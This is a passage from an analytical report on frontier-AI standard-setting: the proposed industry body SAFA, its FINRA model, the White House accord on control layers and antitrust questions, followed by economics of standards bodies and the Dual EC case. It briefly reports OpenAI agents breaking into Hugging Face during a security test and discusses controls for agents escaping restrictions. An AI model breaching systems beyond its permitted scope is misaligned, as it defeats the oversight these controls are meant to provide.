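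INCITS has to follow ANSI's rules on openness and balance when it writes its frontier standard, whereas three companies founding their own body can decide who joins and who votes. But the plan for this body began as a proposal for one with government backing.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body to test the most capable AI models before release. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain was "probably only a few short years away".

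Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The requirement would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

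Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would develop the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

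Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussions.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under Hassabis's plan, a company could have ignored the standards body during the voluntary period.

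Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He said he would spend more time on policy.

### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would have overseen the new body.

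A draft executive order then stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. In a Chinese article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since the two executives may have persuaded officials. Both articles retell a report by The Information that relied on unnamed people, so neither confirms the other.

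Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Both also had commercial reasons to object. Meta competes with the three companies that would have the most influence over the new body, and Nvidia could sell fewer chips if developers slowed down.

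According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Hassabis promoted his proposal for a standards body again on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

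The public statements therefore show that the companies were cooperating and that Hassabis's proposal was their starting point. The name SAFA, the launch date and the details of its functions come from The Information's unnamed sources. Stan notes that her publication, The Next Web, did not verify the report.

The accounts also differ on who would run SAFA. ETV Bharat says the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists him among several people under discussion and says the companies had not formally approached some of them. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Few people have the expertise to advise such a body, and many of them have ties to a developer or to the government's testers.

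### What SAFA would do

The reported plan gives SAFA four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before their release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors and certify those who meet them.

The third task could make the biggest difference to existing policies. Suppose two companies have each promised to test their models for dangerous cyber capabilities. One gives its testers a month and the finished model, while the other gives them three days and an earlier version. Both can say they kept their promise. A common standard could set a minimum testing time and require companies to test the version they will release.

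Common qualifications for auditors would address a similar problem. Without them, a developer could hire a firm that knows how to inspect paperwork but not how to test whether an AI agent can escape its controls.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the government, but some members doubted that it had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, which could leave two bodies evaluating the same model. The plan did not settle how the two bodies would divide the work, or what would happen if one found a danger that the other had missed.

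Membership was also undecided. The organisers did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would write.

Open-source developers have particular reason to care about the wording. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and block access after an incident, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot reliably do either. If SAFA based its incident rules on practices at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly offer their best models as online services, an open-source developer might be unable to comply, however careful it was before release.

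### How FINRA works

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms and charges them fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches markets for manipulation and handles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

Much of FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join, and the SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. If FINRA suspects a broker has cheated customers, it can demand records, hold a hearing, and fine the broker or ban them from working for any member firm. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Firms cannot escape an unfavourable decision by leaving FINRA, because they would generally lose the right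 to do business with the public.

The SEC also protects people outside the industry. If member firms wrote a rule that made it harder for new competitors to enter the market, the SEC could refuse to approve it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | SEC | US government backing | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary at first, then compulsory for frontier models | Membership undecided |
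| Board | More public than industry governors | Majority of independent experts | Leadership under discussion |
| Penalty for failure | Fine, suspension or ban | Eventually, no US release | Enforcement powers not set out |

SAFA would therefore have FINRA's industry backing without the legal powers that make FINRA's decisions binding. If SAFA concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer could ignore the finding or leave the body. Other members might expel the company or criticise it publicly, but they could not keep the model off the market. SAFA would have even less influence over Chinese developers. TechCentral noted that Hassabis had not explained how a US body would compel them to submit their models. Without legal powers, SAFA could not threaten to exclude them from the American market.

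The companies and the White House could not add a government supervisor later by agreement alone. According to Fortune, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority is for financial markets, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could supervise AI testing with similar powers.

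Even FINRA's structure might not prevent conflicts of interest in frontier AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare developers that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave a poor rating risked losing the customer. FINRA has a majority of public governors partly to limit such conflicts, but those governors may have conflicts too.

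Nguyen and her co-writers propose that only funders outside the industry pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". AI companies could still pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep companies from funding the rules they must follow, while using their money for the most expensive part of the work. But AI companies can usually offer the specialists who write the rules more than outside funders can.

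The article also warns that an AI evaluator would uncover national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations have never done. It might discover, for example, that a model can find a way into a widely used operating system. If it published the details, attackers could use them, but if it kept the whole result secret, the public could not judge whether the developer had fixed the problem. An evaluator with early access to every leading company's models would also be a major target for spies.

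### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

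The one-page accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Technical controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

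For example, if an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during a test, the technical controls should detect the breach. The internal team would find out why the restriction failed, the auditor would check that the fix worked, and the board committee would be told the cause and the result of the check. The accord does not specify how often an agent may breach the restrictions before the company must stop the test.

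The accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies promised to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. SAFA could do that work, but so could an informal group of the six signatories.

Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had reportedly opposed a new regulator. It fits Zuckerberg's views better than SAFA would, because each company remains responsible for its own controls and no outside body can block a release. He called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

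The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding". WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the agreement's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". California could enforce any of the agreement's promises that a signatory includes in its published framework.

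Administration officials met representatives of the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. A White House statement quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* set these dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce plans for controls to stop models accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
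| 31 January 2027 | Have in place "minimum internal standards for internal controls" |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes another part of the statement, in which the companies agree to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls. They therefore have to publish a schedule by the end of December, but the controls may come later.

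The statement also does not require the signatories to adopt a common text, so their "minimum internal standards" could be six different sets of rules. It calls for companies to hire auditors a month before they must have those standards in place. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but cannot judge whether it meets the minimum standards until they are written.

If SAFA launches in early 2027, it will start certifying auditors after the signatories have chosen theirs. If those auditors don't meet its requirements, SAFA would have to exempt them, give them time to qualify, or tell its founders to replace firms they had just hired.

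### Why the developers want a standards body

Concern about safety is a plausible motive. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test, and researchers had resigned from leading developers, publicly warning about the risks. A shared incident-reporting system could help one company avoid repeating another's failure. This would benefit them all, because a serious accident at one company could lead to restrictions on the others.

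The incidents help explain why the developers kept working on the plan after the executive order stalled, but not why the proposal began. Hassabis had spent months briefing officials and other companies before July, and the Hugging Face attack became public only after he published his essay.

The companies may also want to avoid unpredictable government action. TechCentral linked the industry's support for Hassabis's plan to a government shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month earlier. The shutdown showed that Washington could suddenly stop access to a leading system. A company could prepare more easily for a 30-day review with published criteria than for an emergency order.

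Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, and both Amodei and Hassabis supported a system that could eventually keep a model off the US market. OpenAI was still calling for a government regulator in September. These positions do not fit neatly with critics' suspicion that companies create self-regulatory bodies to forestall stricter laws.

But companies can support a law while trying to influence its contents. Axios reported that the heads of the leading developers wanted national rules instead of differing state laws. If Congress later adopted SAFA's tests, the three founders would already be following them, much as companies with published safety frameworks had less to change under the EU Code. A working industry body could also make legislation seem less urgent. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers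 sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution without solving the problem.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said everyone agreed that AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was over who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome. But his objection could hold even if the developers are sincere, because rules written only to prevent accidents can still protect incumbents.

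The risk comes largely from fixed costs. Suppose preparing a model for review costs $5 million. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $50 million. A month's delay would also hurt the smaller company more if it had only one product to sell.

Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would reduce this problem, but a start-up that built a highly capable model could lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. The safety reason for removing it is that a company's size does not determine how dangerous its model is. SAFA could help smaller developers by basing fees on revenue and offering free testing tools.

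The plan to leave Meta out of the first evaluations is evidence that the founders did not mainly want to burden their rivals. In the short term, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would bear costs that Meta avoided. They would also gain influence over the tests that Meta might face later, and could advertise that their models had passed. Hassabis told Axios that being subject to testing could become "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset".

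### The antitrust dispute

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agreed on how to test whether a model can break into a computer network would each still be free to decide what to build and when to release it. But an agreement not to train a more capable model for six months would directly restrict competition, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

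In September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as part of his call to slow development. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the three companies did not need a waiver to discuss safety and had already been doing so for several weeks. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allowed such cooperation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They pointed to an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity.

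Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. On 15 September, he said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He thought they were seeking barriers to entry. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, new barriers would harm a market that is working well.

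Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticized the request for an exemption, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out. The article also described a much larger request than Amodei's, for a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown.

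None of SAFA's reported functions includes slowing development, so Lehane's argument that the companies need no waiver is fairly strong as long as SAFA keeps to testing, incident reports and auditing. But Hassabis's original proposal included coordinating an industry-wide slowdown, which would be much harder to defend under antitrust law if SAFA did it without a government supervisor.

SAFA's membership rules will also affect its legal position. A 2004 US law limits the antitrust damages a standards body may have to pay, but only if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. A body controlled by its three founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would struggle to meet those conditions. Even if it met them, the founders could still face antitrust claims of their own, because the protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

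## What the cases show about drafts and large firms

The table compares the eight cases. Incumbents are firms already established in the market that a standard would affect.

| Case | Who wrote the base draft | What incumbents stood to gain or lose | Legal or market pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | An IETF working group, with an editor from Mozilla | Browser makers and large websites gained speed and security; banks lost passive monitoring | Browsers and large websites deployed it early | In wide use; ETSI published a variant that suited the banks |
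| Do Not Track | Members of a W3C working group | Advertisers would have lost data and revenue | Nothing penalised refusal | W3C closed the project in 2019 |
| UL 4600 | Philip Koopman, with UL | Developers gained a recognised way to argue that a car is safe, but had to do the work | No legal duty; public concern after a fatal crash | UL published it in 2020; nobody knows how many firms conform |
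| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Rivals gained access to more tools and gave up little | Strong market pressure as compatible tools multiplied | The main competing products support it |
| EU harmonised standards | JTC 21's working groups | Providers gain an easier way to show compliance but may have to change their practices | The AI Act, though legislators postponed the high-risk rules | One standard in force; the others are late |
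| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts | Providers gain easier compliance but accept detailed measures on testing and reporting | The AI Act | 21 organisations signed all of it, xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused |
| US frontier AI standard | Unknown for the INCITS text; NIST for two broader drafts | Developers could gain a standard close to their own frameworks | California requires large developers to describe how they use standards | No finished text |
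| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning its rules | Founders gain influence over the tests; some rivals fear higher costs | No law; a voluntary White House accord | Launch unconfirmed |

Small drafting teams finished sooner. Koopman's draft of UL 4600 became a standard in 13 months and the EU's experts took nine months, while the TLS group took four years and JTC 21 is still working. Legal or market pressure is a better guide than team size to which texts companies used. TLS 1.3 spread quickly although a large open group wrote it, and the number of users of UL 4600, which began with one author, is unknown.

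Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, and the small teams may have had easier jobs. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, and the first version of MCP left logging in to remote servers for later.

### What a complete draft does

A committee that starts without a draft has to agree on what the standard covers before it can argue about any requirement. A complete draft already sets the scope, so members who want a different scope must ask for a change. The draft also defines the terms. In a long text, dozens of clauses may depend on one definition, so anyone who wants a different definition has to work out how it would affect each clause. Objectors therefore need time and expertise as well as a good argument, and they do better if they bring replacement wording.

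In 2003, an ISO committee was well into writing a standard for random number generators, which computers use to make encryption keys. Of the 24 countries that voted on its draft, 19 approved it, and most of the roughly 150 comments asked for minor corrections. The United States objected to the whole document, saying it lacked depth, and attached a 153-page replacement already written in ISO's format. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that ISO switched to the American text and published a standard two years later. The paper calls this a takeover. American influence in ISO may well have mattered, but the committee could have dismissed the complaint more easily if it had come without a replacement.

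Committees do not always adopt a complete text. ISO/IEC 42001 was already a published standard when companies wanted JTC 21 to use it for quality management, but their effort failed because the AI Act uses "risk" in a different sense. Intel's model of safe driving was also complete, but Intel's competitors sat on the committee, knew the model was Intel's, and opposed it. In both disputes, the opponents had already worked out what they wanted the standard to do.

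Authors have most influence over passages that nobody else has a reason to change, such as MCP's basic method of listing and calling tools.

### Reputation and quality at the IETF

A draft may also succeed because of who wrote it. This effect is hard to measure, since well-known engineers may also write better drafts. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) found a way to separate the effect of the author's name from that of the draft's quality.

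When someone submitted a draft to the IETF, its staff emailed out the title, authors and abstract. Between 2000 and 2003, they often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. They did not use reputation to decide which names to leave out, and the draft itself still listed every author.

Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group. They compared drafts where "et al." hid a chair's name with drafts where it hid only other names. This comparison mattered because drafts submitted in the rush before a meeting tended to do worse anyway.

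The main sample contained 3,719 drafts that people had submitted on their own initiative. The IETF published 5.5% of those with no chair among the authors and no "et al." in the email announcement. A chair's name in the announcement raised the chance of publication by 10 percentage points. When "et al." hid the name, the chair's advantage fell by 6.6 points, to 3.4. The visible name therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

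This effect is surprisingly large, given that readers could find the name in a minute. The likely reason is that few people opened the drafts. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and engineers needed some way to choose among them. Drafts came up on more mailing lists when the announcement showed a chair's name. Discussion can improve a draft as well as advertise it, so a little early attention may have made a lasting difference.

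Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether reviewers let chairs publish weaker work. If so, the chairs' published documents should have drawn fewer citations. Later IETF documents cited them more often than other authors' documents, and patents cited both about equally often. Results for academic journals were inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that a known name was a useful sign of quality. This is reasonable, but citations are imperfect evidence because IETF authors may also prefer to cite prominent colleagues.

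The result was different for 1,326 working-group drafts. The IETF published 47% of these, and hiding a chair's name made no measurable difference. Simcoe and Waguespack think this is because the groups had already decided that the work was important, so people read it whoever the author was. Members of a working group probably also knew who was writing its drafts, even when "et al." replaced a name.

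The study is therefore good evidence that reputation helps an unsolicited proposal get read, but much weaker evidence about what happens once a committee has adopted a base draft. The main result also depends on only 127 drafts in which the announcement hid a chair's name. When Simcoe and Waguespack added more controls, the number of documents an author had published mattered, but the title of chair no longer did. Readers may have responded more to a record of successful work than to rank.

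### A flawed standard from a trusted source

The American text that ISO accepted included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, which NIST and ANSI also standardised. Dual EC's history shows what can happen when the people responsible for a standard trust an author whose work they cannot check.

A generator of this kind starts with a small amount of true randomness and expands it into a long series of numbers. Some of these become secret keys, while others are sent unencrypted over the network. An attacker who can work out the secret numbers from the public ones can read encrypted messages.

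Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is impractical. In simplified form, the generator calculates *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. If whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they could multiply an output, *sQ*, by *d* to get *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and every output after it.

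The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had supplied the Dual EC generator. John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees named as authors of its standard, had not designed the generator and knew he could not assess it. In a note on a draft section about its security, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked others, including the "NSA guys", to look the section over.

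In October 2004, Kelsey asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public half of a random key pair. The private half of such a pair is the information an attacker needs. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q* and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the rejected method would have made it much harder for the designers to know the private half. Kelsey later said he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

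Outsiders knew even less. NIST's workshop documents named no designer, and according to the website *Dual EC DRBG*, it is unclear whether the ANSI and ISO committees knew where the generator came from. Kelsey said that ANSI's "public review" had been "not very public". The price of ANSI and ISO standards also discouraged independent researchers from examining them.

People who did examine Dual EC found problems quickly. NIST published a draft in December 2005. By March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, had sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was more biased than its supporters had admitted. In May, two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack and wrote that there was no reason to use the generator. NIST published its standard in June without removing the bias. Gjøsteen had missed the deadline for comments, but NIST acted on other comments that also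 arrived late.

According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door to the ANSI committee in 2005, and the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the attack publicly in August 2007. NIST kept Dual EC in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos, NIST strongly recommended against using the generator.

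NIST's outside advisers reviewed the episode in 2014 and blamed a lack of expertise within NIST and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. They said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted", as quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*.

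The evidence that the NSA planted the weakness deliberately is strong but partly indirect, since it relies on press accounts of the memos and on emails such as Johnson's. Review clearly failed, whatever the NSA intended. More reviewers would have helped only if NIST had been willing to believe them over the author. The TLS 1.3 group did better because it published every draft and changed the text when outside cryptographers found attacks.

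### The war of attrition

A strong draft helps its author only if other firms eventually accept it. Two firms may both want a standard and still spend months arguing about whose text to use. According to *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009), *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) was the first to model this as a war of attrition, a fight that hurts both sides while it lasts and ends when one gives up.

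Suppose each firm earns *a* if its own text becomes the standard and a smaller amount, *b*, if its rival's text does. Each month of waiting costs each firm *c*. A firm can concede now and take *b*, or hold out and hope its rival concedes first.

Holding out for a short time *dt* costs c·dt. If the rival concedes at rate λ, there is a chance of λ·dt that it will do so during that time, which would earn the firm an extra a − b. In the symmetric equilibrium, both firms behave the same way and neither can do better by changing its behaviour. The cost of waiting a little longer must then equal the expected gain:

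c = λ(a − b), so λ = c/(a − b)

Levin (2004) derives the same rate in *Wars of Attrition*. Because either firm may concede, the fight ends at rate 2λ, and the expected delay is 1/(2λ), which equals (a − b)/(2c).

For example, if *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *c* is 1, each firm concedes at a rate of 0.25 a month and the expected delay is two months. If *b* falls to 2, the rate falls to 0.125 and the delay doubles to four months. The winner earns the same in both examples, but the loser has more reason to resist when losing is worse. Higher stakes do not always cause more delay, because the expected delay stays the same if *a* − *b* and *c* both double.

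In equilibrium, a firm that holds out earns no more on average than the *b* it would get by conceding at once, because waiting costs cancel out the whole benefit of winning. In the first example, each firm can therefore expect to earn 6 after waiting costs, compared with 8 if they had tossed a coin at the start.

Farrell and Simcoe add a reason not to choose between the texts by coin toss. If the texts differ in quality and each firm knows only how good its own is, the firm with the better text will hold out longer, so the delay helps the committee choose the better one. But a firm may also hold out because waiting does it little harm. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so a slow committee may favour the large firms' texts.

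The model also has an equilibrium with no fight, in which one firm concedes immediately because it expects the other never to concede. Farrell and Simcoe think this is likely when everyone already looks to one company to set the standard, as computer makers may once have looked to IBM. Anthropic had no such position, but its rivals still adopted MCP without promoting a directly competing protocol.

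A firm that gains from delay has a negative *c*, so it never concedes. Levin shows that even a small chance of meeting such an opponent changes how ordinary firms behave. If the two firms are otherwise alike, the one with less to gain from winning will sometimes concede immediately. A firm can therefore benefit from convincing its rivals that it gains from delay, even if it doesn't.

A neutral decision-maker can end a war of attrition by choosing one of the texts if, as in the model, each side would rather have its rival's text than no standard. The advertisers in the Do Not Track dispute preferred no standard, and they left two months after the W3C chairs chose the June draft of the compliance document. The type of deadline matters for the same reason. If someone will pick a text once the deadline passes, every firm has a reason to settle. ISO instead cancels the project when its deadline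 passes, which is what an opponent of the standard wants.

A firm can also try to set a standard without a committee, by committing to a design and hoping that others follow. In Farrell and Saloner's model, a committee is slower but more likely to get everyone onto the same standard, and it gives better results overall. It does better still if its members can act alone while the talks continue, as browser makers did when they released draft versions of TLS 1.3.

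### Commercial stakes and delay at the IETF

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012), Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict slows a real standards body. In his model, unlike the war of attrition, firms can win over opponents with concessions, such as a technical compromise or a promise to license a patent cheaply, and their proposals can improve while they talk. Some delay is therefore worthwhile. Talks last too long when the winner gains a private advantage and sharing it with the losers is costly.

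Simcoe's data cover 1993 to 2003, when the internet became commercial. Companies' share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. For each working group, he calculated the share of email addresses on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio and used it to measure how much commercial interest a subject attracted.

Technical difficulty could also explain why commercially important standards took longer. To allow for this, Simcoe compared them with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing as standards. These documents often come from the same groups and go through the same steps, but firms have little reason to fight over them. If difficult subjects or slow chairs caused the delay, these documents should have slowed down as well.

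As the commercial share of a group rose from 60% to 100%, its standards took steadily longer, while the time taken by the other documents changed little or not at all. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, compared with the other documents. Commercial participation grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra delay. The average standard took 774 days.

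The estimated effect fell to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months in total, when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group. Authors might have given up on a disputed standard and published it as an ordinary document, which would hide some of the conflict. Simcoe therefore looked at how often the first version used formal words such as "must" and "shall", which suggest that the authors meant to write a standard. This method gave a larger but less precise estimate of 12.3 days per point.

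Two other results support the idea that firms were protecting their products. Delays were greatest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were introducing new products, and smallest for the older protocols underneath. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer than the ordinary delays would predict. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in return for agreement, since they could not trade patents or offer support in other committees. The second result is less certain because it was smaller and not statistically significant when he compared documents from the same group.

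The study is good evidence that conflict over private benefits slowed the IETF. It covers only compatibility standards at one organisation and does not show that anyone delayed a text on purpose. An engineer who sincerely preferred a design their employer already sold would produce the same pattern.

Concessions can also weaken a standard, as they may have when Intel's working group settled for a list of assumptions. One can therefore learn little from how quickly a committee agrees without knowing what it left out.

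### When firms support, delay, block or leave

The war of attrition leaves out what a firm earns if there is no standard, which we can call *n*. In the first example above, a firm earns 10 under its own text and 6 under its rival's. If *n* is 0, the firm will eventually accept the rival's text. If *n* is 7, it would rather have no standard than the rival's text, though it would still prefer its own.

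A law can change the answer by lowering *n*. If meeting a new legal duty without a standard costs the firm 5, *n* falls from 7 to 2 and the rival's text becomes attractive. Market pressure also lowers *n* when customers stop buying products that cannot connect to others. *n* is often low from the start for a compatibility standard, but for a safety standard it may be high until a law, customer or insurer lowers it.

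Together with *a*, *b* and *c*, this gives four conditions:

- **Support:** the firm expects to do better under the likely text than with no standard, and any improvement it could win is worth less than the cost of holding out.
- **Delay:** the firm would accept either text in the end, but a − b is large compared with *c*, or waiting earns it money.
- **Blocking:** the firm would do better with no standard than with the likely text, and the standard cannot pass or work without its consent.
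- **Exit:** the firm dislikes the likely text and cannot stop it, but loses little by leaving, because nobody can make it comply or another forum will take its proposal.

Most of the cases fit the conditions. OpenAI and Google had good reason to support MCP, advertisers could block Do Not Track just by ignoring it, and the banks had another route through ETSI. The US frontier standard is too new to test any of the conditions, since nobody outside INCITS knows who has objected to what.

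UL 4600 fits the condition on support least well. Uber, Aurora and Argo AI helped write a safety standard that no law required them to follow, and it is hard to see what they gained over having no standard. They supported it partly because it let them choose their own design and definition of safety, so it restricted them little. They may also have feared that someone else would write a stricter standard if they did nothing. In that case, *n* should include the risk of a worse text later, which outsiders can rarely measure.

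The EU's harmonised standards fit the condition on delay poorly. Providers had reason to hurry for most of the project, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which does look like a war of attrition, explains the delay to only one standard. Simcoe could subtract ordinary delays, such as those caused by technical difficulty, because he had other documents for comparison. Nobody has a similar comparison for JTC 21, so its slowness cannot show how much the firms resisted.

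The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the weakest example of blocking. Meta and Nvidia had no vote on the government-backed body that came before it, and their rivals did not need their consent to start testing models. Even so, one account says public opposition from the two companies' chief executives stalled the executive order. If that account is right, their power came from influence over the White House rather than committee rules. That power was also limited, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without a government supervisor.

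Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code is the hardest exit to explain, because Meta still had to comply with the AI Act. xAI's decision to sign only the chapter it could accept fits the condition better. Meta may have expected the AI Office to accept its methods, or it may have thought that signing would commit it to the drafters' reading of the law. Either would make refusing less of a disadvantage than it looks from outside. But other large developers with similar resources faced the same law and signed, so a company's own view of its legal risk can outweigh the incentives it shares with its competitors.

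## Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Most of the evidence on when firms support, delay or block a standard comes from the internet and other older technologies. Frontier AI differs from these in several ways, some of which were already worrying people who wanted safety standards years ago. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) quotes a 2019 report for GovAI, a research organisation, in which Peter Cihon warned that committees were concentrating on market efficiency and ethics. He thought this might not be enough to create, for example, "a culture of responsible deployment".

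O'Keefe and colleagues renewed his call in their essay. They feared that lawmakers would overlook good safety practices unless someone turned them into standards in time, and suggested investigating a new standards body for the most advanced AI. The body would publish its standards for free and could start or revise a standard very quickly. A reply posted below the essay, apparently by Cihon, pointed out that standards normally spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest, so it is hard for them to "influence the vanguard". In frontier AI, the leading companies' models cause the most concern.

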